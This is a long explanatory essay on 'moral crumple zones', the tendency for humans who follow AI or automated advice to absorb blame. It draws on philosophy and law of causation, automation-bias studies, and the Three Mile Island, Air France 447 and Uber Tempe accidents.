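# Moral crumple zones and the blame for following AI advice

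## What a moral crumple zone is, and what changes when the machine only advises

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term in a study of accidents involving reactors, aircraft and self-driving cars, which largely run themselves. Other researchers have since applied the term to software that only gives advice, such as a diagnosis, a credit recommendation or an answer to a question, and leaves the decision to a person.

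Suppose a bank buys a model that recommends whether to grant or refuse a loan. A loan officer reads each recommendation, makes the decision and signs it. An audit later shows that the bank has refused applicants from one ethnic group far more often than other applicants with the same income and debts. The bank (the deployer) blames the officer, who signed every refusal. The company that built the model (the developer) replies that the model only made recommendations. The officer did refuse those applicants, but did not choose the model, never saw the data behind it, and could hardly have noticed a pattern spread over thousands of files from the few reviewed each day.

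### Elish's definition

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019; preprint 2016) used the term for cases in which responsibility "may be misattributed to a human actor" who had little control over the automated system. The name comes from the part of a car's body that buckles in a crash to absorb the force. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's standing, while the nearest human operator takes the blame.

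The idea grew out of work on aviation. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, traced the history of autopilots and cruise control and found that responsibility stayed with humans even as machines took over more of their work. A related, older phrase, "liability sponge", describes a person who absorbs liability. Elish uses it for operators' tendency to end up in that position, and keeps "moral crumple zone" for the larger arrangement, which includes the design of the system and press coverage of its failures.

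That arrangement is why Elish calls the concept more than a name for a scapegoat. A moral crumple zone can form without anyone choosing whom to blame, because the rules around a system may leave only one party to blame. Elish's clearest example is the certification of autopilots in the United States. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Decades of research have shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, but certification doesn't cover the handover itself. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed. Elish found versions of this pattern in the aftermath of the Three Mile Island reactor accident, the loss of Air France Flight 447 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018.

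An early wording of the idea put more emphasis on deliberate design. University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, which announced a conference talk in 2016, described the human as a component "intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties. In the 2019 paper, the component "bears the brunt". Both versions allow for accident as well as intention, but the later one fits the autopilot case better because the pilot can end up with the blame without anyone having intended it.

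Elish did not set out a formal test, but the definition contains one, with three elements:

- The person had limited control over what the system did.
- The blame that reached the person was out of proportion to that control.
- The system came out of the affair looking faultless.

Many cases are not moral crumple zones. In 1969 Milton Packin appealed a speeding ticket in New Jersey, arguing that the cruise control had been driving, and the judge rejected the argument. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes*, an article from the summer of 2015, treats the case as an easy one because Packin could both switch on the cruise control and set the speed, so the person blamed was the one in control.

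Elish gives a counterexample in which the operators did not become a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Newspapers wrote of a computer mistake, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, apart from patients' reports of pain, and that the story reached the public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians may have escaped blame because they plainly could have done nothing to prevent the overdoses. If so, blame falls on people who look as if they could have stepped in, and a person who follows advice nearly always looks like that.

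### Cause, moral responsibility, blame and liability

The second element of the test, blame out of proportion to control, is hard to apply because people use "responsibility" to mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these meanings with a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. A person is causally responsible for a harm if what they did was one of its causes, even a minor one. They are morally responsible if they also could in practice have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. Blame is the resentment, demand for an apology or punishment that other people direct at someone, and a person deserves it only if they were morally responsible and also fell short of a standard of care. Liability is a legal duty to pay for the harm or, in criminal law, exposure to punishment.

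The loan officer was causally responsible for the refusals, but moral responsibility for the discrimination is much more doubtful, since the officer had little chance of foreseeing it. The officer may still be blamed. Legal liability may fall on the employer instead, because employers often have to pay for their staff's negligence under vicarious liability. This protects the employee's finances more than their reputation. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that, in English medical cases, a claim of this kind against a hospital still rests on a finding that the individual clinician was at fault.

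Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, and left theories of legal liability aside. Elish suggests that these perceptions still influence official reports and court decisions, and that people who believe they are at fault may never press their legal rights. A headline that blames a pilot is evidence of how people assign blame, but not of who would lose in court. It also doesn't settle how much blame the pilot deserved, which requires a judgement about what the pilot could control and foresee.

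Partial fault makes that judgement even harder. A person can be careless and still be a moral crumple zone, because the test is whether they took more than their share of the blame. Porter and colleagues give the safety driver in the Uber crash as an example. In their view the driver had certainly been negligent, but the driver alone carried the criminal liability.

### From machines that act to machines that advise

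Elish borrows a ten-level scale of automation from the engineers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. Elish's main cases involve machines that carried out actions while a human was there to watch and step in. An advisory system sits lower on the scale. It produces a prediction, a recommendation or an answer, and nothing happens until a person acts on it.

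Companies that sell advisory systems stress this difference. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, take the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which read a cancer patient's record and gave the doctor a ranked list of recommended treatments. An IBM consultant said, "Watson does not make decisions on what a doctor should do." This is the enabling framing, the view that an AI adviser only helps someone to act, so the person who followed the advice is responsible for the act and any harm from it. Whether or not the framing is sound, Smith and colleagues say that it makes the clinician a moral crumple zone who insulates the developer from the consequences of the system's errors.

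Makers may also have a commercial reason to keep their systems advisory. Lawton and colleagues note that approval is cheaper and quicker for a system that its maker presents as clinical support than for one presented as diagnostic.

Framing the output as advice works roughly as certification does for the autopilot. If the maker has said from the start that the output is a suggestion for a professional to review, a wrong suggestion counts as the reviewer's failure rather than the product's. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends drugs a patient should not take. The blame falls on the nurse, whose job has become to catch the chatbot's mistakes, rather than on the chatbot. The nurse is the "human in the loop", the person who must review or approve an output before it takes effect.

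Advice is a harder case than autopilots because the user seems to have complete control. A pilot may have only seconds to understand what the autopilot has done, while a loan officer can reread the file, phone the applicant, or reject the model's advice. Nothing formally prevents a refusal, and in some jobs nothing prevents it in practice either. In those jobs, the person who follows bad advice may deserve most of the blame. Anyone who calls the user a moral crumple zone has to show that the user's power to refuse was more limited than it looked, and there are three usual reasons why it might be.

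The most obvious obstacle to checking advice is lack of time. Checking it properly can take as long as doing the work without it, and an employer who bought the system to save time may not allow for that. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty is fair only if the person can carry it out with the abilities and support they have. By that standard, it is unfair to require someone with three minutes per file to check every output.

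A doctor may also lack the knowledge to judge a system's advice. Lawton and colleagues imagine a system that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor can accept or replace the recommendation, but may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Smith and colleagues argue that a hospital uses such a system because it can draw conclusions that a doctor cannot. A doctor who disagrees with it therefore has no easy way to tell whether it has erred or detected something the doctor missed, and may be wrong either to follow it or to overrule it. They concede that their argument would be weaker for a system that could explain itself adequately, though they doubt that complex systems ever will.

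The last is authority. Smith and colleagues describe a doctor whose hospital has paid for the system based on official guidance, whose insurer expects doctors to use it, and whose patient has asked for it. The doctor can still refuse, but refusing has consequences. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) makes a similar distinction for officials. A properly accountable person has both something to lose from punishment and real discretion, while a person in a moral crumple zone has something to lose but lacks that discretion.

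Researchers disagree about how much the form of the advice matters. Lawton and colleagues prefer systems that show the likely results of each treatment without recommending one, because doctors could then reason with the information in their usual way and accept liability for their own decision. Smith and colleagues expect this to help less. They argue that if a doctor cannot see how the system arrived at its probabilities, and has been told that those probabilities are better than any human estimate, they will influence the decision much as a recommendation would, though perhaps less.

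### Automation bias

Even a user with the time, knowledge and authority to question a system's advice may not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output more than its accuracy warrants. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result from this bias. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system gave no prompt. A loan officer commits the first by refusing a sound applicant because the model recommended it, and the second by missing an obvious fraud because the model didn't flag it.

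The effect can be large. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a mammography experiment in which inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the AI suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare good advice with bad advice, not with no advice, so part of the gap comes from good advice helping the readers. Training may not remove the problem. Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians who had been taught about AI. Sánchez treats this evidence as suggestive because it comes from single studies or from designs with known weaknesses.

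*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a milder effect in its pathology experiment, in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and from a wrong judgement to a correct one in 29. Time pressure did not change how often they made the harmful switches, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The 7% is out of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right, so it understates how often experts gave way when they were right and the system was wrong.

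Automation bias complicates blame because it is a predictable human failing. A user who gives in to it has made a real mistake. But if trained people regularly make the same mistake under the same conditions, one more instance is weak evidence that this user was careless, and a developer who relies on users to catch errors is using a check with a known weakness.

None of this establishes that users of AI advice take the blame in practice. People might instead blame the machine, its maker or the employer. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports experiments in which people shifted responsibility onto the human in a human-AI team, but the results may not carry over to workplaces such as banks and hospital wards. So we first need to find out who gets blamed when someone follows AI advice and harm results.

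It is also unclear whether blaming users weakens the pressure on developers to make their systems safe, or whether that pressure returns through customers who stop buying. A 2015 Quartz article argued that designers have an incentive to give a driver just enough control for a court to find the driver at fault. Smith and colleagues similarly claim that removing the moral crumple zone in medicine would make developers think harder about the safety of their products. Both arguments are about incentives and don't draw on observations of what developers did. Blaming users could also hurt developers. Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians who fear blame may turn the machine off, and a developer whose customers do that loses business.

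## Does calling advice "enabling" move responsibility to the person who acts?

Companies that sell AI systems as decision support rarely explain why that description should affect who is responsible for harm. If they spelled out their reasoning, it would probably run like this:

1. An advisory system only gives its user information or a recommendation.
2. The user, who is free to reject it and understands the situation, chooses to act on it.
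3. When a free and informed person chooses an act, that person is responsible for the harm it causes.
4. The system's developer therefore bears little or no responsibility for the harm.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the user and the developer could both be responsible. The argument also needs the premise that any responsibility the user takes on reduces the developer's by the same amount.

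### Where the argument comes from

Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is worse, other things being equal, than enabling someone else to do it. Criminal law has a related distinction between the principal, who commits the crime, and the accomplice, who contributes to it through the principal. Gardner's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a contract killing. A pays B to kill an enemy, C sells B the gun, and D reminds B how much B hates the victim. B is the principal and the others are accomplices. But A may be a gang boss and B a minion, so the distinction doesn't settle which of them is more to blame. Similarly, calling a developer an enabler describes how the developer contributed to a harm but doesn't settle how much blame the developer deserves.

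The idea that the user's choice frees the developer of responsibility for the harm comes from H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré's 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. They argued that a later person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves an earlier person of criminal responsibility for the result. Lawyers call this breaking the chain of causation. Du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, examines how the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams built on this idea in 1989. Under Williams's "autonomy doctrine", the last person to make a free choice is responsible for what follows, along with any accomplices.

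In *Kennedy (No 2)*, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, relied on both works in ruling that a man who supplied a drug had not caused the death of the user who injected himself with it. A developer who makes the enabling argument is comparing itself to the supplier. The comparison holds only if the person who follows bad advice is like the user who injected himself.

### Advice gives people a reason to act

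"Enabling" fits selling someone a ladder, which lets the buyer climb but gives them no reason to. A recommendation does give a reason, and Gardner suggests that this difference helps explain how far courts extend responsibility. If a police officer investigating a burglary steals the homeowner's wallet, a court would be unlikely to hold the burglar responsible for the second theft, even though the burglary created the opportunity for it. If a doctor treats a stabbing victim incompetently, courts are more willing to hold the attacker responsible for the result, presumably because the stabbing gave the doctor a reason to act. A dosage recommendation also gives a doctor a reason to act, so in this respect it is closer to the stabbing than to the burglary.

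The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a test that supports the same conclusion. The more expectable a person's reaction is, the less likely it is to break the causal chain, even if it is voluntary. Du Bois-Pedain prefers this test to Hart and Honoré's because it fits more of the cases that courts have decided. Following advice is a highly expectable reaction to it. For some products, a developer may be right to reply that the expected reaction is to check the advice first, but automation bias makes unchecked reliance expectable too.

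Feinberg's test is a matter of degree. If a slight push is enough to get someone to act, the act is mostly their own, so a system that confirms the dose a doctor had already chosen contributes little to the prescription. A system that hardly recommends anything, such as a tool that finds the right page of a drug handbook, only enables, and a doctor who misreads the page can't blame the tool. But "enabling" is misleading when a company applies it to a system that tells people what to do.

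### Whether the choice was free and informed

Hart and Honoré were describing a person who "intends to exploit the situation created by the first". The user in *Kennedy* knew that he was injecting a drug and meant to do it. A doctor who follows a wrong dosage recommendation means to treat the patient and doesn't know that the dose is harmful. Williams's version requires the later person to have "full knowledge of what he is doing". It is unclear whether a doctor who knows the drug and the dose, but not the harm, meets this requirement.

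The Court of Appeal faced a similar puzzle in *Field*. The defendant had encouraged a man to drink large amounts of whisky, intending the drink to kill him. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, but the court upheld the conviction. It accepted a comparison with a weak swimmer who heads out to sea because a false friend has promised to help if anything goes wrong. Du Bois-Pedain accepts that the swimmer was wrong about the danger, but thinks the comparison fails for the drinker because people don't usually drink in company for safety.

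Someone who follows wrong advice is more like the swimmer than the drinker, because they rely on a false assurance that the act is safe. The friend lied and the developer probably didn't, which affects how much blame each deserves, but the swimmer and the user are equally ill-informed.

Many people ask for advice because they can't judge the matter themselves, and they often can't judge the answer either. So the people who most need the advice tend to be the least informed when they decide to follow it.

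The choice may also not be fully free. Williams made an exception for a later person who acts under pressure caused by the earlier person's conduct. A junior doctor with no time to check a recommendation is under pressure, but mostly from the hospital. Lack of time is therefore a better reason to hold the hospital responsible, as the deployer, than to hold the developer responsible, unless the developer sold the system by promising it would save that time.

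A free and foolish choice by the later person doesn't always clear the earlier person of responsibility. When an attacker wounds someone and negligent treatment then kills the victim, courts may treat both the attacker and the doctor as causes of the death. These cases are a doubtful guide to the responsibility of careless developers, because judges may be reluctant to let a violent attacker benefit from a doctor's mistake. *Dorset Yacht*, an English negligence case that Gardner discusses, is a closer match. A government department took young offenders on a trip to the seaside, where they vandalised some yachts. Although they chose to do this, Gardner explains that the department could still be responsible because the offenders' behaviour was rather predictable.

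### Three users of the same wrong advice

Moral responsibility, unlike mere causation, depends on what a person could control and foresee. Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, calls these the control and epistemic conditions. They closely match Elish's description of operators with "limited knowledge, capacity, or control". Among people who receive identical advice, some may meet both conditions and others neither.

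Suppose an advisory system tells three people to take methotrexate every day. It gives the correct number of tablets, but people with rheumatoid arthritis usually take the drug once a week, and taking it daily can kill them.

A rheumatologist with a free afternoon reads the answer while writing a prescription. The rheumatologist has prescribed the drug for years, knows that daily use is dangerous, and could look it up if in doubt. This doctor has control and knowledge, and deserves serious blame for copying the answer into the prescription. The rheumatologist would be a moral crumple zone only if the blame went well beyond that failure.

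A junior doctor gets the same answer on a night shift, two minutes before seeing the next patient. The doctor is free to reject it and could check it quickly in a drug handbook, but there isn't time to look up every drug, so the doctor would first have to suspect that something is wrong. The doctor's share of the blame depends largely on what happened before that night. A doctor who skipped a training session on high-risk drugs is partly at fault for not knowing about the risk, but more of the fault is the hospital's if it never offered the training and left one doctor to cover several wards.

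A patient at home asks a chatbot how to take the tablets and is told to take them once a day. The patient has as much control as the rheumatologist, since nobody else decides whether to swallow them and there is no hurry, but lacks the rheumatologist's knowledge. People take many drugs once a day, so the answer doesn't seem dangerous. The patient would be careless to follow it if the pharmacy's label said "once a week". Without such a clue, the patient is hardly responsible at all, despite being completely free to refuse.

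The enabling framing treats these people alike because each chose to act, although their responsibility ranges from almost none to a great deal. The developer built and tested the same system in all three cases. How careless the developer was can still depend on the intended users, because a company that sells only to rheumatologists can expect more checking than one that offers the same answers to the public. But what matters is what the company could expect before it released the system, not whether a particular user later turned out to be careless.

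### Responsibility is not a fixed sum

In *Sharing Responsibility* (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected the idea that every harm comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to divide among the people involved. If it did, the developer would bear little responsibility when a careless rheumatologist read the answer and nearly all of it when a patient did, for exactly the same work. Kiener quotes Zimmerman's line that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". In the standard example, two assassins shoot someone at the same moment, each with a fatal bullet. Each is fully responsible for the death, though not solely responsible.

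Bad advice usually causes harm in a different way. The patient takes the wrong dose only if the system gives the wrong answer and someone acts on it. In Kiener's parallel, a self-driving car's software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. The owner has fitted tyres with poor grip in the wet, and the car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone.

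Philosophers disagree about whether people in such cases are less responsible than someone who causes a harm alone. On one view, responsibility is proportional to a person's causal contribution, which depends on what causation is. The developer and the user each contribute less than a sole cause would if causation is a transfer of energy, but just as much if it means making the difference between harm and no harm.

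Kiener holds that each person's responsibility depends on that person's own connection to the harm, but doesn't settle how large it is. A change to the methotrexate example shows why this is plausible. Suppose the junior doctor had got the wrong dose from an old handbook, because of a printing error that nobody could have prevented. The doctor's failure to check would be just as serious, even though nobody else would share the blame. If removing the developer doesn't increase the doctor's responsibility, it is hard to see why the doctor's carelessness should reduce the developer's.

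In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that people can be more or less complicit in someone else's wrong, depending on factors such as how bad the wrong was, how much they contributed, what they knew, and whether they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A developer who tested a system thoroughly and never wanted anyone to misuse it might bear little blame, but that would be because of its own conduct rather than because the user is guilty.

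Complicity is also an awkward model for bad advice because it requires a wrongdoer to be complicit with. The patient who takes methotrexate every day has done nothing wrong. Criminal lawyers call someone who is deceived or drugged into causing harm an "innocent agent", and Gardner explains that the deceiver then counts as having caused the harm directly. A developer who made an honest mistake doesn't fit that category either. Their position is closer to ordinary negligence, which depends on whether someone took reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm.

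### Why blaming the user can still protect the developer

Responsibility can seem like a fixed sum partly because some related things are fixed. Gardner notes that a damages payment is finite, which tempts lawyers to think that causal contribution is finite too and that the best defence is to accuse someone else. Duties can also be divided. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor is responsible for prescribing the right drug and a patient for taking it correctly. People can easily mistake this division of duties in advance for a division of responsibility after something goes wrong. But a patient needs correct instructions to take a drug correctly, so one person's failure may lead directly to another's.

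Kiener argues that AI usually produces "responsibility abundance", in which many engineers, testers, regulators and users are all responsible for the same harm. Holding all of them to account is impractical because time and attention are limited, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that one solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility, since it isn't unjust to demand answers from a person who has agreed to give them.

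Kiener may overstate this dilemma. Kiener also says that people with a higher degree of responsibility may be the right ones to approach first, which would give an inquiry a principled place to start. The danger is that an inquiry will instead start with whoever is easiest to find, such as the doctor who signed the prescription. If the hospital then disciplines the doctor and closes the case, blaming the doctor protects the developer in practice, although the developer is no less responsible. Public opinion may add to this effect if people generally shift responsibility onto the human, as participants did in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*.

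Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability rather than blame. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it has harmed. On this account, people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. In Kiener's example, a lorry driver kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him.

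By this standard, the developer, the hospital and the junior doctor in the methotrexate case would all owe the patient's family an explanation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that act on a user's behalf. It argues that the user and the provider can each be fully answerable for one harm, and distinguishes two kinds of answer. Someone with a justification can show that their conduct wasn't wrong, while someone with an excuse admits that it was wrong but explains why they don't deserve blame. The two-minute limit may give the junior doctor a good excuse, but it doesn't excuse a developer who had months to test the system.

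### The case for holding users responsible

Users still bear some responsibility for acting on AI advice. Patients rely on a doctor's signature because it means a trained person has made a decision. The signature would mean little if "the system recommended it" were always a sufficient excuse, and doctors who expected to escape blame this way would have less reason to check the recommendation.

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson describe a system that highlights the points on which two documents disagree. An official who doesn't know how the system works can still read the documents and see whether it found the right points. Similarly, anyone who suspects an error about methotrexate can look up the usual dosing schedule in a standard reference. When a check takes seconds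 and the user has reason to make it, not understanding how the model works is no excuse.

A deeper objection is that excusing users may leave nobody responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. Developers may be unable to predict or control what such machines will do. If lack of knowledge and control excuses the junior doctor, it seems it should excuse the developers too.

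Baum and colleagues reply that someone who had no chance to prevent a particular harm may still have had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type. The developer couldn't have predicted this wrong answer about methotrexate, but it could have predicted that a system that answers medical questions would sometimes get a dose wrong, and could have tested the system on the drugs for which a mistake is most dangerous. The same reasoning applies to the doctor who skipped the training session. It narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because nobody could have anticipated some kinds of harm.

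Kiener would say that people are answerable even then, and that once they have given a proper account there may be no further need for blame. Critics can object that an explanation from someone who did nothing wrong isn't what people usually mean by responsibility. They can also object that a gap in blame remains, though whether it matters depends on the purpose of blame.

Schmitz and Bryson agree with Matthias that responsibility gaps are dangerous, and want public bodies to trace every decision to an accountable human. That human must have discretion, which a person in a moral crumple zone lacks, and must be able to verify the system's output at least within some agreed margin. They assume that the purpose of accountability is to maintain or improve how a society works. Punishing the junior doctor does little for that purpose if the next doctor on the night shift also has two minutes. The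 hospital can change the rota and the developer can change the error rate, though how strongly the threat of liability would push them to do so is a question for economics.

The deployer may have to answer for the decision to use the system at all. Baum and colleagues argue that people who can't genuinely oversee an AI agent have a duty to hold off deploying it. The same reasoning applies to advice. A hospital that wants to hold its doctors responsible for checking dosage recommendations has to give them the time and training to do it, or not use the system.

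## Blame after accidents and in workplaces that use AI tools

Whether people get blamed for a bad result after following AI advice is a separate question from whether they deserve the blame. Some evidence on who gets blamed comes from histories of famous accidents, and some from researchers who have observed or interviewed people using AI tools at work.

Elish retold famous accidents to point out a pattern in how people assigned blame afterwards, not to add to what investigators already knew about the causes. Elish was unlikely to choose an accident that didn't fit the pattern, so the cases can show how operators come to be blamed but not how often. The cases also involve machines that acted rather than gave advice.

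### Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from a reactor while trying to clear a clogged pipe. Automatic safety systems shut the reactor down and started backup pumps, as designed. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. Water from the backup pumps couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.

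The operators in the control room faced a mass of alarms, but no indicator showed that the test valves were closed. They had to infer the amount of cooling water from the reading for an auxiliary tank, which stayed full while the reactor lost water. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium melted.

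Less than two weeks later, the front page of the *Los Angeles Times* carried the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish traces the early coverage to press releases from the plant's management, the state governor's office and the nuclear regulator. An Associated Press report opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it especially hard to control.

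The presidential commission that investigated the accident found fault with both the people and the design. It called the problems at the plant "systemic", and one of its main recommendations was to pay more attention to how people use control rooms. But it wrote in its opening pages that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". Twenty years later, a journalist in a television documentary still said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone.

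Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to blaming them so much more than their managers, who had known for weeks that the pipe kept clogging and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Workers had also been following orders when they cut corners on testing and documenting the valves to save money.

The case fits one part of Elish's definition less well. Blaming the operators is supposed to protect the technology's reputation, but the accident became a standard argument against nuclear power in the United States. If the blame protected anyone, it was probably the plant's managers and designers.

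### Air France Flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris ran into ice crystals that blocked its Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. The plane also switched to a mode in which its computers no longer prevented a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. A pilot can recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but one of the two junior pilots in the cockpit raised it.

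The stall warning soon became misleading. The plane's angle grew so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning restarted. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

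France's air accident investigators reported in 2012 that the causes of the crash included poor training and confusing feedback from the plane as well as the crew's mistakes. American news coverage focused on the crew. A typical CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had started replacing the sensors on A330s, though not yet on the one that crashed.

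Elish explains this partly by the gap in certification, which covered the autopilot but not the handover to a startled crew. Elish also notes that the two younger pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbus planes, where they spent more time monitoring than flying, and people's skills fade when a machine does the work. Yet a decades-old American regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computers control.

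The criminal case against Airbus and Air France continued long after Elish's paper. French judges dismissed it in 2019, but a higher court ordered a trial. In 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It accepted that they had made some careless errors but found no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On May 21, 2026, the Paris appeal court reversed that decision, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

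In a separate document, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court listed the faults it had found. Airbus, the developer, was negligent in four ways:

- The cockpit display didn't give the crew a message in the first seconds explaining where the failure had come from.
- Airbus hadn't introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall.
- It had rated failures of the speed sensors as "major" when a rating of "hazardous" would have grounded the plane.
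- It had been slow to warn airlines about the risk of icing.

Air France, the deployer, had failed to train its crews for this situation and had learned too little from its own similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

Most of these faults concern the handover, the part of the system that certification left out. They involve what the display showed the pilots, what the pilots had practised, and what they had been told about the sensors. The court also rejected the defence's argument that the pilots' errors alone caused the crash and broke the chain of causation. A developer makes a similar argument when it says its product only enabled a user to act.

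The ruling may have put more of the blame on Air France and Airbus than Elish would. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which seems to leave no responsibility for the pilots. Elish thought the pilots should have had enough time and knowledge to recover from the stall, even though the system had prepared them badly for it.

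The verdict also isn't final. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and Air France said it would appeal too. A Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), said that the fines amounted to a few minutes of either company's revenue and that analysts didn't expect regulators to change their view of the accident. But the president of the victims' association, whose son died in the crash, said that the pilots had been "rehabilitated".

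So the pilots did not remain a moral crumple zone permanently. Shifting the blame took seventeen years, the recovery of the flight recorders from the ocean floor, and a group of families who kept pursuing the case after it had failed twice. People harmed by a wrong answer from an advisory system will rarely get an investigation on that scale.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

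The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software reclassified her several times without ever identifying her as a pedestrian or predicting her path. Fortune (2019) reported from the NTSB's documents that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time the software determined that a crash was imminent, avoiding it would have required harder braking than its settings allowed. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking just to soften an impact, and relied on the driver to step in. It had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

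Vasquez had a much better chance of preventing the harm than the operators at Three Mile Island. She had the ordinary view of the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for long periods towards where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. In an early interview, summarised in the NTSB's preliminary report, Vasquez said that she had been monitoring the system's interface and hadn't used her phones until she called for help. In its final report, the NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

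The same report calls long spells of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the drop in attention when people watch a machine that usually works. It criticises Uber for failing to recognise and counter that risk. According to Streetsblog, the company had cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one five months before the crash, and its Arizona test team had no formal safety plan.

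The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, by regulation, but a reader could easily take that wording as a ranking of blame, with the driver first.

People in authority had started assigning blame much earlier. Elish records that within days of the crash the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charging the driver. Television stations and websites repeatedly showed the footage of Vasquez glancing down. The county's own prosecutor had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, and passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) decided there was "no basis for criminal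 liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office didn't explain its reasons.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which Scripps News describes as a felony with a minimum sentence of a year in prison. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Riess and Sottile add that the court would classify the offence as a misdemeanour only if she completed the sentence successfully.

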